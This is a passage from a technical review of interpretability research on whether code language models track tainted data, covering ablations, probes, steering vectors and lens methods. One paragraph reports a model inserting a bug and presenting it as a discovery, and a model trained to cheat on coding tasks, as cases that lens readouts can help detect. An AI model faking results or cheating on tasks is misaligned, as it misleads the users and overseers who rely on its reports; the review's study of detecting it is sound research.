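Here $\bar m$ is the head's largest attention weight, averaged over functions, and $\bar H$ is the entropy of its attention, which is high when the head spreads its attention widely. A negative score means that the head concentrates more on safe code. The five top-ranked heads all scored between −0.41 and −0.49. Al Atiiq and colleagues conclude that these heads, which they call "safety detectors", recognise safe patterns such as bounds checks, and that the model classifies code as vulnerable when it finds none.

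But the score doesn't depend on what a head attends to, and a difference in length could produce it. Take a head that spreads its attention evenly over every token. On a function of $n$ tokens, its largest weight is $1/n$ and its entropy is $\ln n$. If safe functions had 100 tokens and vulnerable ones 400, its score would be

$$(0.0025 - 0.01) + 0.5\,(\ln 100 - \ln 400) \approx -0.70$$

This head would outrank all five without detecting anything. The vulnerable functions were probably much longer than the safe ones. Al Atiiq and colleagues counted 25,000 to 220,000 active units per layer for vulnerable functions and 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones. Counts as high as 220,000 must add up many token positions, so they grow with function length. The paper used equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions but doesn't mention matching them by length.

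The ablations, which disable part of the model, are better evidence. Al Atiiq and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with their average, or set the output of a head or a group of neurons to zero. They tested only functions that the intact model had classified correctly, so both columns start at 100%:

| Part disabled | Vulnerable functions still classified correctly (%) | Safe functions still classified correctly (%) |
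|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 27.7 | 94.6 |
| Layer 7 | 19.3 | 63.1 |
| Layer 10 | 19.3 | 96.9 |
| Layer 11 | 6.0 | 64.9 |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6 | 94.1 |
| Head 2 in layer 0 | 61.5 | 95.1 |

These components clearly affect the verdict, but not in the way the theory predicts. If the model calls code vulnerable whenever its safety detectors are inactive, disabling a detector should make it call more safe code vulnerable. Of the five supposed detectors, only head 2 in layer 0 has a reported ablation. Without it, the model still recognised 95% of the safe functions but missed 38% of the vulnerable ones, as one would expect if the head helps detect vulnerable code.

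A simpler explanation is that Gemma calls code safe by default. The percentages in the table exactly match counts of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If those are the functions it classified correctly, out of 236 of each kind, it missed almost two thirds of the vulnerable ones before any intervention. Damage may then just return the model to its usual answer. Comparing the 20 neurons with random sets of 20 from the same layer would show whether the effect is specific to them, but the paper reports no such comparison.

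### A sanitizer on the wrong variable

Even if the five heads recognise safe patterns, that wouldn't make them part of a taint tracker. In the earlier example of a misplaced sanitizer, the program calls `escape` on `a` but puts `b`, which holds a request field, into the query. Sanitizing `b` instead makes the program safe. A head that detects calls to `escape` would respond to both versions, so to tell them apart the model must also determine whether the sanitized variable is the one in the query. The equivalent for the memory errors in PrimeVul would be a function that checks the length `m` but copies `n` bytes.

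Al Atiiq and colleagues suggest that an attacker could add irrelevant checks to vulnerable code to make the model call it safe, but they didn't test this attack.

The two versions also allow a sharper ablation test. Let $s$ be the model's score for "vulnerable", and compare the effect of disabling a head on each version:

$$D = \big(s^{\text{off}}_{\text{right}} - s_{\text{right}}\big) - \big(s^{\text{off}}_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

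"Right" and "wrong" refer to the variable that the program sanitizes. If the head only detects `escape`, disabling the head should raise both scores by about the same amount, leaving $D$ close to zero. If it carries the effect of the sanitizer to the query, disabling it should raise the score mainly for the version that sanitizes the right variable, making $D$ positive. None of the intervention studies here ran this test.

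### Heads that probes find and heads that matter

The Gemma study ranked heads by their attention patterns. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) tested whether ranking heads with probes identifies the ones that influence what a model writes.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved Python programming tasks, sometimes with an added instruction to be careless, and CodeQL labelled the resulting programs. This gave 9,342 pairs of a safe and a vulnerable program for the same task. The pairs cover five flaws: path traversal, cross-site scripting, code injection (running a user's text as code), unsafe deserialization (rebuilding objects from data in a format that can hide commands) and improper certificate validation (failing to check a server's identity). Improper certificate validation doesn't depend on taint in the same way as the other four.

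For the first ranking, they trained a linear probe on each head's output to distinguish safe from vulnerable programs. For the second, they set one head's output to zero and measured how the model's preference between the two programs changed. With $L(r)$ for the average log-probability per token that the model gives to program $r$, the preference and the head's effect are

$$\delta = L(r_{\text{safe}}) - L(r_{\text{vuln}}), \qquad \Delta = \delta_{\text{head off}} - \delta_{\text{normal}}$$

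averaged over many pairs. A negative $\Delta$ means that the head had favoured the safe program.

The two rankings hardly agreed. Their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between −0.07 and 0.02 for all five flaws. With 256 heads tested, the random error in this correlation is about 0.06, so even a true correlation of 0.2 would probably have been detectable. The most influential head for each flaw ranked between 64th and 249th by probe accuracy.

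Probe accuracy may still help find influential heads, because Yan and Yao tested only the 256 of 1,024 heads with the highest probe accuracy. Leaving out the lower-ranked heads can hide a correlation, much as height is a poor predictor of success among professional basketball players. For path traversal, no head's probe reached 65% accuracy, so noise may account for much of that ranking. Disabling heads one at a time can also miss heads that compensate for each other. Still, choosing a few heads by probe accuracy would probably miss the most influential ones.

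A large effect doesn't show that a head tracks data flow, because the safe and vulnerable programs are separate solutions to a task and can differ in many ways. For example, a head that makes the model prefer `json` to `pickle`, a Python format that can run hidden commands when loaded, would have a large $\Delta$ for unsafe deserialization without representing where the data comes from.

### How large a circuit is the search allowed to find?

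Researchers looking for a small group of components responsible for a behaviour have to decide how many to keep. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) showed how much that number matters for a simpler behaviour, code models' preference for Python over Rust, C# or PHP.

They disabled each attention head and MLP in turn, kept those with the largest effects, and searched for a smaller group that reproduced most of their joint effect. They called the preference localised if this group shifted the model towards the other language significantly more than 30 random groups of the same size did. They tested five models with three languages, for 15 combinations. When the search could keep 12 components, it localised the preference only in CodeLlama-7B with Rust. When it could keep 40, it localised the preference in that combination and five others.

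The choice of prompts mattered even more. Kumar and colleagues call a set of prompts a "probe", although it involves no trained classifier. Their main set consists of short functions followed by a label naming the language, so the model has to choose a language with its next token. The measured difference between the languages was about 1.6 out of a possible 2 on these prompts, but only about 0.01 on ordinary code, because there the model was rarely about to write a word that identifies the language. The search localised nothing on ordinary code because there was almost no preference to explain.

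The results of security studies also depend on how many components researchers test and where they look. Al Atiiq and colleagues disabled 20 neurons and looked for them in only four layers, and Yan and Yao tested 256 heads. A study with other limits might have found a more compact circuit, a larger one or none. The success rate Kumar and colleagues found with 40 components may be somewhat too high, because they appear to have selected and tested the components on the same prompts, which favours the selected group over random ones.

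### Neurons for malicious code

The neurons linked to a security judgement also differ between models. In *Which Neurons Detect Malicious Code?*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used 1,500 malicious and 1,500 harmless Python packages to search for neurons that help or hinder malware detection in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Amplifying the helpful neurons and suppressing those that hinder detection could raise accuracy, while doing the reverse made the models give nearly all packages the same label. The size and consistency of these effects depended heavily on the model, and each model represented the behaviour differently.

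Accuracy can rise without any improvement in detection. Suppose a model calls almost every package harmless. Its accuracy on balanced data is close to 50%, even if it gives malicious packages slightly higher scores. A neuron that pushes every answer towards "malicious" could raise accuracy by moving those higher scores across the threshold, though pushing too far would label every package malicious. AUROC would distinguish this shift from better detection, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

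Malware detection is also a different task from taint tracking. A malicious package is written to do harm, so no untrusted input needs to enter it. A detector could trace stolen passwords from a file to a network connection, but a suspicious web address or a long encoded string may be enough to identify the package as malicious.

### Steering towards secure code

Instead of disabling components, *steering* adds a vector to the activations while the model writes:

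$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \bar h_{\text{secure}} - \bar h_{\text{insecure}}$$

The vector $v$ is the average difference between activations for secure and insecure code, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it is added. Apart from its length, $v$ is the direction Melo and colleagues computed from vulnerable and repaired functions, with the sign reversed. If adding $v$ changes the generated code, the model's later computation responds to that direction.

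Yu and colleagues used the probes described earlier to steer Qwen2.5-Coder, with a separate correction for each of nine flaw types. At every token, the method adds a flaw's correction only if a probe detects signs of that flaw in the current activations. The corrections weaken as the program gets longer. The researchers assessed security with CodeQL and used HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks with tests, to measure whether the model could still write working code. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

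| Correction | Secure when steered towards security (%) | Secure when steered away from it (%) | HumanEval tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 76.8 | 79.9 |
| Average difference | 84.0 | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| Direction from the probe | 84.3 | 80.4 | 82.0 |
| Vector from a small trained network | 85.7 | 75.9 | 81.2 |

The abstract reports the best security gain (8.9 points) and the best HumanEval gain (2.1 points) together, but they come from different versions of the method. Security gains were small on the other two models. The share of secure programs rose from 83.8% to at most 85.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 87.8% to at most 88.5% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Their HumanEval scores improved more, by up to 4.3 and 3.1 points respectively.

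In the third column, steering away from security with the probe's direction *raised* the share of secure programs from 76.8% to 80.4%, which is a problem for the idea that these vectors control security. Yu and colleagues suspect that the nine corrections partly cancelled out because this version added all of them at once. That could explain a weak effect, but not an improvement. The study doesn't report a control with random vectors of the same size, which would show how much of the gain comes from disturbing the model in any direction.

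The decay is essential for working code. Without it, the probe-based version wrote 85.8% secure programs but solved only 69.6% of the HumanEval tasks.

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, used one vector for all flaws. They showed a model a secure and an insecure snippet labelled A and B, and measured its activations at the letter of each answer. The average difference over 50 Python pairs gave them the vector, which they added at a single layer. They then tested the models on 91 programming prompts in Python and C/C++, with unit tests for function and two static analysers for security. These are the results in per cent:

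| Model | Working and secure: steered away | Working and secure: unsteered | Working and secure: steered towards | Working: unsteered | Working: steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.6 | 33.0 | 34.9 | 52.9 | 53.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.6 | 49.7 | 52.9 | 75.9 | 78.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.1 | 44.2 | 48.7 | 73.2 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 47.3 | 52.8 | 60.3 | 80.3 | 84.4 |
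| CodeLlama 7B | 42.9 | 42.1 | 48.2 | 68.1 | 65.7 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 42.2 | 45.5 | 46.4 | 73.0 | 72.9 |

Steering towards security raised the scores of all six models by 0.9 to 7.5 points, and mostly maintained or increased the share of working programs. Steering away from security lowered the score for four models and slightly raised it for the other two. In Llama 3.1, stronger steering in either direction produced fewer working programs.

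A small experiment tried steering on SQL injection alone in Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The experimenter computed a vector from 22 pairs of prompts that led to safe or unsafe queries. Applying the vector at layer 23 raised the number of safe completions from 6 (33%) to 15 (83%) on only 18 test prompts. A language model judged the results, and the experimenter checked those for layer 23 by hand but didn't test whether the programs worked.

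One C# example suggests that some didn't. The original completion inserted a department name into the SQL text. The steered completion put a question mark there but, in the part shown, never supplied the name. At twice the steering strength, the query became a long run of question marks joined by "AND". Layer 23 is the last layer of Phi-1.5, so no attention follows it and the vector acts almost directly on the next-token scores. The vector can make a question mark more likely, but no later layer can use it to trace where a variable came from.

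### Changing the style of code without following a flow

Yan and Yao's steering results show more clearly what such vectors change. They added the average difference between safe and vulnerable programs to heads chosen either by probe accuracy or by knockout. A third version also added a vector for functional correctness, at heads chosen by their effect on correctness. Each cell gives the percentage of vulnerable programs, then the percentage of working ones:

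| Flaw | Unsteered | Heads chosen by probe | Heads chosen by knockout | Knockout, with correctness vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 / 72.9 | 34.3 / 77.1 | 27.1 / 54.3 | 30.0 / 61.4 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 / 90.2 | 52.9 / 90.2 | 17.6 / 78.4 | 3.9 / 82.3 |
| Code injection | 51.0 / 25.5 | 45.1 / 25.5 | 33.3 / 9.8 | 37.2 / 27.5 |
| Certificate validation | 5.9 / 41.2 | 9.8 / 55.2 | 7.8 / 60.8 | 7.8 / 60.8 |
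| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 / 58.8 | 23.5 / 70.6 | 19.6 / 54.9 | 0.0 / 94.1 |

Choosing heads by knockout reduced vulnerabilities more than choosing them by probe, although the probe did almost as well for deserialization. These figures are optimistic because Yan and Yao chose the best settings on the test questions. With settings chosen on separate data, the third version still beat the unsteered model on a combined score for security and correctness for four of the five flaws.

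The effect of steering seems to vary with the type of repair. Steering worked best on deserialization, where most safe programs replace a dangerous function, usually from `pickle`, with a safer one, and on cross-site scripting, where most add a check or similar guard. It reduced vulnerabilities least for path traversal and certificate validation, where over half of the pairs had no clear repair pattern. Five flaws are too few to establish a rule, and certificate validation had little room to improve because only 3 of 51 programs were vulnerable at the start. But the pattern would fit with a vector that mainly represents common repairs. Replacing `pickle` with `json` removes the danger of hidden commands no matter who supplied the data, so a model can do it without knowing whether the data is tainted.

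The way researchers build these vectors also makes it hard for them to isolate taint. One of the pairs Wendlinger and colleagues used comes down to this:

```python
os.system("ls " + user_input)          # insecure
subprocess.run(["ls", user_input])     # secure
```

The user controls `user_input` in both versions. If the model represents this the same way in each, subtracting one set of activations from the other removes it. The remaining difference could reflect that tainted text no longer reaches a shell, but it could equally reflect that the code calls a different function and passes the command as a list. Adding the vector may therefore make the model choose `subprocess.run` for any command, tainted or not.

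Their example of successful steering fits this reading. When steered away from security, the model joined three values into an SQL command, two of them from a web form. When steered towards security, it used placeholders for those three values and for a fourth, the constant `'buy'`, which no user can influence. That is good code that many programmers would write, but it shows a preference for placeholders rather than a decision based on taint.

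Researchers could distinguish the two explanations with a second steering vector, computed from the same pairs but with `user_input` replaced by a constant such as `"docs"`. The versions in each pair would still differ in style, but neither would contain tainted data. If this vector improved security as much as the original, the improvement wouldn't depend on any representation of the flow. If the original did clearly better, the difference between the two vectors would be worth examining for such a representation.

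## Reading intermediate layers as words

A *lens* translates a vector from an intermediate layer into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. It doesn't need labelled code, unlike most probes and steering vectors for security. A researcher could use a lens to see whether "injection" or "untrusted" ranks high just after a model has read a database query.

Nobody seems to have published a lens study of taint, or of how models represent injection flaws in code they read. The nearest work is *a steering vector for sql injection vulnerabilities in phi 1*, which also reported the Phi-1.5 steering experiment described earlier. It measured how much each layer contributed to the model's scores for tokens typical of SQL injection, and found that the last three layers, 21 to 23, contributed most. This shows where the model determines the wording of a query it is writing, which it could do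 without tracking where a variable came from. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) applied a lens to CodeLlama-7b as it closed nested calls with up to 12 open brackets. The correct token appeared only from the middle layers onwards, but the task concerns syntax rather than data flow.

Some lens studies look for "injection" in the sense of prompt injection, where untrusted text contains instructions meant for the language model. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) builds a detector for such attacks from the ranks of words like "injection", "fake" and "fraud". A model could recognise these attacks without being able to trace a variable through a program.

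### Three ways to turn a vector into words

A language model ends by multiplying its final vector by an output matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score. The *logit lens* applies the same step early, to the vector $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before its output matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The top word is the one the model would produce if the later layers added nothing. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right part of speech, and the layers after those gave better guesses.

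The logit lens relies on a concept being represented by the same direction at every layer. This is roughly true near the end of a model but often false in earlier layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the method fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

The *tuned lens*, from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), adds a learned correction for each layer:

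$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Researchers fit $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the readout matches the model's final output as closely as possible. The top word is therefore a guess at what the model will eventually predict, which can hide intermediate steps. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have 8 legs. A tuned lens can learn that vectors encoding "spider" tend to lead to the output "8" in this context, and rank "8" first long before the model has computed it.

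Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic replaced the learned correction with an average of measured effects, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their *Jacobian lens* is

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a matrix showing how much each component of the final vector at position $t'$ changes when a component of the earlier vector at position $t$ changes slightly. Position $t'$ can be the same as $t$ or any later one. $J_\ell$ is the average of this matrix over positions and over 1,000 samples of ordinary text. A word ranks high if vectors like this one tend to make the model more likely to output that word, now or later. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

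A toy model shows why the last two methods differ. Let $s$ be 1 when a vector encodes "spider" and 0 otherwise, and suppose it is 1 in 1% of contexts. Later layers pass $s$ on as the score for "spider", and also compute a score for "eight":

$$\text{eight} = 2\max\!\big(0,\; s - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

The score for "eight" always equals $s$, so a regression gives "eight" the same weight as "spider". But the slope of this formula is 0 when $s = 0$ and 2 when $s = 1$, so its average is $0.01 \times 2 = 0.02$, and the Jacobian lens would show "spider" and almost no "eight". *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, also argues that a tiny nudge doesn't set off the later computation that a full-strength concept would.

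The averaging could also hide a taint signal. If the signal affects a model's output mainly during security reviews, which are rare in ordinary text, its average effect may be too small for the lens to detect.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known but unstated intermediate step. The Jacobian lens recovered the most steps on every set, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. The tuned lens recovered almost none on the two sets where the next token was only a full stop or a line break. In roughly the first third of the model, none of the lenses gave meaningful words. The tuned lens still predicted the output better than the logit lens there, but almost entirely because of $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input, so a plausible list of words may not depend on the input program at all.

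### A bug that nobody pointed out

Gurnee and colleagues include one example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads faulty code and the prompt doesn't mention a bug. The Jacobian lens readout from the model's intermediate layers contained the word "ERROR". The word by itself doesn't identify the error or the line that causes it.

The *oracle lens*, a more elaborate method, gave more detail. It uses a second trained model to propose short phrases whose vectors add up to approximately the activation. On a buggy program, at layer 67 of Claude Haiku 4.5 (on a scale where 100 is the end of the model), the phrases included "delete keys while iterating" and "TypeError: dictionary changed". The readout came from the indentation before the function's `return`, and when the researchers let the model continue from there, it just wrote `return d`.

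A function with this bug might contain the following:

```python
for k in d:
    if d[k] is None:
        del d[k]
return d
```

Python raises a `RuntimeError` if a dictionary changes size during a loop over it, so the readout describes the problem correctly but names the wrong type of error. The phrases could also contain details that the oracle model added. Gurnee and colleagues limit this by rewarding the oracle only for reconstructing the activation, but its phrases account for just 31% of the variance on average.

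Finding this bug doesn't require following a value through assignments. The loop and the deletion both use the name `d`, and deleting from a dictionary inside a loop over it is a well-known mistake that a model could recognise as a pattern. This version would be a stricter test:

```python
target = a
for k in b:
    target.pop(k, None)
```

The code is safe as long as `a` and `b` are different dictionaries. It fails if the first line is `target = b` or the loop runs over `a`, but not if both are. Varying the two choices gives four programs with the same structure as the SQL design. If "ERROR" ranked higher in the two faulty programs than in the two safe ones, the model must have connected `target` to the dictionary it refers to.

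The paper's other examples with code concern the model's intentions. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a codebase, so it decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout as the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared as it began to describe the edit. In another, a model was trained to cheat on coding tasks. "Fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared in its readouts at the start of its answers to ordinary coding requests, but almost never appeared in a normal model's readouts. These readouts could help catch a dishonest coding agent, but they don't show which variable a user controls.

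### Exchanging two words inside the model

A word in a readout may have no effect on the answer. To test for an effect, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two words inside an activation. Let $v_s$ and $v_t$ be the directions that the lens assigns to the words "spider" and "ant", and put them side by side in a matrix $V$. The swap is

$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Here $V^{\dagger}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, gives the amount of each of the two directions in $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. If $h$ contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", $h'$ contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The rest of the vector stays the same. On the question about web-spinning animals, this swap changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6.

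On 50 such questions, the swap produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The questions tested general knowledge. The researchers don't report a swap on the buggy code, so we don't know whether "ERROR" affected anything the model did with that program.

A swap could also succeed just because the direction for "ant" contains some of the direction for "6". In that case, swapping the animals should work at the same layers as swapping the answers directly. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediates took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers. The review reproduced the main results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, but the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts, so this check may not carry over to every model.

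The technique also works much better for some concepts than for others. When the researchers swapped one country for another in questions about capitals, languages and so on, the answer changed to match in 42 of 48 trials. When they swapped numbers, it changed to match in none of 48. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens readout, as taint is likely to.

The researchers built a probe for each unspoken intermediate from average activations, then split the probe's direction into a combination of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part explained about 10 to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the lens part at its original values, the effect of swapping the remainder fell to 6%. This matters for the probes in earlier sections, because a taint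 probe could also succeed by reading mostly information that has little effect on the model's answer. The same split would show whether it does.

### The failed replication on GPT-2

*j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* tested the Jacobian lens on two much smaller models, GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). At each layer, the experimenter recorded how highly each lens ranked the token the model finally predicted. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. The post counts the remaining layer as a win for the Jacobian lens, but the two were practically tied, with reported ranks of 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens.

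The implementation seems sound. With $J_\ell$ set to the identity matrix, it reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives matched direct measurements. But this test measures next-token prediction, which isn't the Jacobian lens's purpose. Gurnee and colleagues themselves found it the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, and call this "a feature rather than a defect". Such a test gives the lens a lower score for ranking "spider" above "8", even though the lens is meant to do that.

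The replication's other measure is harder to dismiss because it scored the lenses on the five tokens after the current position, and the Jacobian lens is defined through effects on later text. In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens trailed the logit lens by 8 to 9 nats, giving those tokens probabilities roughly 3,000 to 8,000 times lower. One reply is that a concept the model could mention if asked needn't appear in the next five tokens. The post also cites the GPT-2 medium result as evidence that the gap grows with model size, but the gap there is 5.0 to 7.3 nats, smaller than in GPT-2 small. The difference between nearby and more distant tokens did grow.

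A shortage of data is a less convincing explanation. The experimenter fitted the lens on 30 samples and then 150, both well below the original 1,000, but on Sonnet 4.5 the method beat the alternatives with only 10. A better explanation may be that the average is unusually noisy in GPT-2. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sample improved the typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to 400, whereas leaving out early tokens made no meaningful difference on Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens is also unusually good on GPT-2, so a correction had less to improve.

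Model size could matter too, because a model that does little multi-step reasoning has few intermediate concepts to find. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models have them. The Qwen result shows that the method can work on a model with 27 billion parameters, but most models in studies of code are smaller. *JLence* reimplements the experiments on four open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, which covers much of that range. The replication would be more informative if it tested GPT-2 on unspoken intermediates, using only questions the model answers correctly.

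It also showed that ranks can mislead. After the experimenter set all but the largest 1% of the numbers in $J_\ell$ to zero, the Jacobian lens appeared to be the better lens at 7 of the 11 layers. But across 60 prompts it ranked only nine different tokens first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often the correct next token, so a lens can score well on rank by favouring them whatever the input.

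### Letting the model finish from its own vector

All three lenses replace the model's later layers with a matrix. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, kept the real layers and removed the program instead. Their *context-stripped decoding* is a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on a program followed by a question about its result, and save the last token's vector after some layer.
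2. Run the model on the question alone, and replace the last token's vector after the same layer with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, then subtract the scores that the question gets without any replacement.

If the model now gives the right answer, the saved vector contained it in a form that the later layers could use without rereading the code. Chen and colleagues call this *readiness*. They also trained a linear probe at each layer, and call the answer *available* once the probe can decode it.

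The study tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 24,300 short Python programs with single-digit answers. The programs covered six kinds of task, including tracking values, conditions, loops and function calls. On average, a probe could detect the answer 10.7 layers before the model was ready to output it, a gap of about 38% of the model's depth. Across 16 models, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42%. A researcher using only a probe would therefore conclude that the model had finished much earlier than it had.

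The definition makes the gap look somewhat more regular than it is. Readiness requires both methods to be correct at the same layer, so it can never come before availability. In about a quarter of the programs, the stripped run was actually right first. A probe can also be right by luck. If it guessed independently among ten digits at each of ten layers, it would be correct at least once 65% of the time:

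$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a "no digit" category. They also report that the main findings hold when a method has to be right at two or three consecutive layers.

A vector that fails the test may still be useful in the original run, because later layers can still attend to the program's tokens. The patching experiments on Qwen3-8B suggest that some models copy the needed value only in late layers. The gap measures for how many layers the last token's vector is insufficient by itself, and the model may still be using the answer during those layers.

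The most interesting comparison uses pairs of programs that do the same work in different forms:

```python
x = 2                      # loop
for _ in range(3):
    x = x + 1

x = 2                      # unrolled
x = x + 1
x = x + 1
x = x + 1
```

The answer became available at about the same depth in both forms, but it was more likely to reach readiness in the loop version. A probe alone would have missed this difference. For programs that update two variables at once, Chen and colleagues traced the difference to the MLPs in layers 25 and 26. Copying these MLPs' outputs from the loop run into the unrolled run closed 82.6% of the gap in the correct answer's score but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers. Outputs from a random program closed 29.5% of the gap and corrected none. MLP outputs this late in the model may largely contain the answer itself. Copying them from unrelated programs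 with the same answer would show how much of the effect depends on the two programs doing the same computation.

Function calls caused a particularly large loss. As call depth rose from one to three, the share of programs that reached readiness and ended with the right answer fell from 61.1% to 2.5%, although the answer still became available at a similar depth in the model. Taint in real programs often passes through several functions, so a taint probe could keep working on such code even when the model can no longer use the information.

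### What a lens test of taint needs

Suppose that "injection" is the top word in the readout after a model has read an SQL query built from a request field. The model may have noticed the flaw, or the query call alone may have produced the word. Programmers discuss SQL injection wherever code builds queries from strings, even when the code is safe.

The four-program design described earlier can separate the two explanations. Let $z$ be the lens's score for "injection" before softmax, read at the line break after the database call. The effect of the flow is the difference between the averages for the vulnerable and the safe programs:

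$$E = \frac{z_1 + z_4}{2} - \frac{z_2 + z_3}{2}$$

Here are invented scores for two models:

| Program | Tainted data reaches the sink? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request field in `a`, query uses `a` | yes | 9.2 | 4.1 |
| 2. Request field in `a`, query uses `b` | no | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 3. Request field in `b`, query uses `a` | no | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 4. Request field in `b`, query uses `b` | yes | 8.9 | 4.3 |

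For Model A, $E = 9.05 - 9.05 = 0$, so the word's score doesn't depend on the flow, even though the word might rank first in every program. The score does depend on the flow in Model B, where $E = 4.2 - 3.1 = 1.1$, although the word might never enter the top hundred. Subtracting scores also removes any constant advantage that a common word has over a rare one.

Unlike a probe, this test uses a direction for "injection" that is fixed before the experiment. A probe trained on the four programs might find a meaningless combination of the two choices, as in the earlier exclusive-or experiments, but such a combination would match the fixed direction only by chance. Repeating the calculation with random words measures how often that happens, and *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* includes random-token controls in its detector for prompt injection. Testing 20 words at 25 layers and 10 positions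 makes 5,000 comparisons, and about 250 would pass a 5% significance test by chance. The experimenter therefore has to choose the words, layers and positions on one set of programs and test them on another.

The wording of the prompt also affects the readout. In experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, mentioning a concept could put it in the readout almost as reliably as telling the model to concentrate on it. A question such as "Does this code have an SQL injection flaw?" could therefore make "injection" more prominent in the readout for all four programs and make a small difference between them harder to detect. Asking whether a user can change what the database runs would be better, because it requires the same analysis without naming the flaw. The experiment should also include a prompt with no question, because the question can determine whether a concept appears at all.

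In one of their experiments, Sonnet 4.5 continued passages whose lines all had about the same width. It broke its own lines in the right place, so it must have been keeping track of the width, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the width, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the model's answer but not where it broke its lines. A model that habitually writes safe queries might likewise use taint without any word for it appearing in the lens.

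The Jacobian lens may also have no suitable word for taint, because each of its directions belongs to a single token. Even "prompt injection" appears as two entries. "Attacker-controlled" needs several tokens, and "user" is a single word but also appears in plenty of harmless code. Gurnee and colleagues found a feature for the loop variable of a countdown loop whose top lens words were unrelated to its apparent meaning. If a model stores taint in a similar feature, the lens could fail to reveal it even if the model tracks taint perfectly.

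Their *template lens* offers a partial solution for phrases. For a phrase $w$, they collect passages that lead up to it without containing it, and average the model's vectors at the end of those passages. With $\mu_w$ for that average, $\mu$ for the overall average and $\Sigma$ for the covariance, the direction is

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. An experimenter could build a direction for "attacker-controlled" from ordinary English and then apply it to the four programs. This is close to training a probe, but one that has never seen the code and so can't have memorised its variable names. The method sometimes skips ahead to the answer as the tuned lens does, so it still needs random phrases as a control.

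Context-stripped decoding avoids the naming problem because the model can answer a question about taint with "yes" or "no". The experimenter would run each of the four programs with the question "Can a user change what the database runs?", then copy the last token's vector into a run with only the question. The first layer where the answers match the actual data flow would show when the model has the result in usable form. But this locates the answer at the end of the prompt, and the model might not have worked out anything about taint while reading the code.

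If a word passes the four-program test, a swap can show whether the model uses it. If it does, swapping "user" and "settings" at the variable in the query should reverse the model's verdict in both directions, while swapping two unrelated words by the same amount should not. The first swap should also work at earlier layers than a swap of "yes" and "no", which would only replace the finished answer.

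If no word passes, the experimenter needs to check whether the lens works on that model's code representations. One simple test is to ask the model for the result of a short Python calculation and see whether the intermediate values appear in the lens's output. For some open models, *jacobian lens* provides fitted lenses, so researchers don't have to fit their own.
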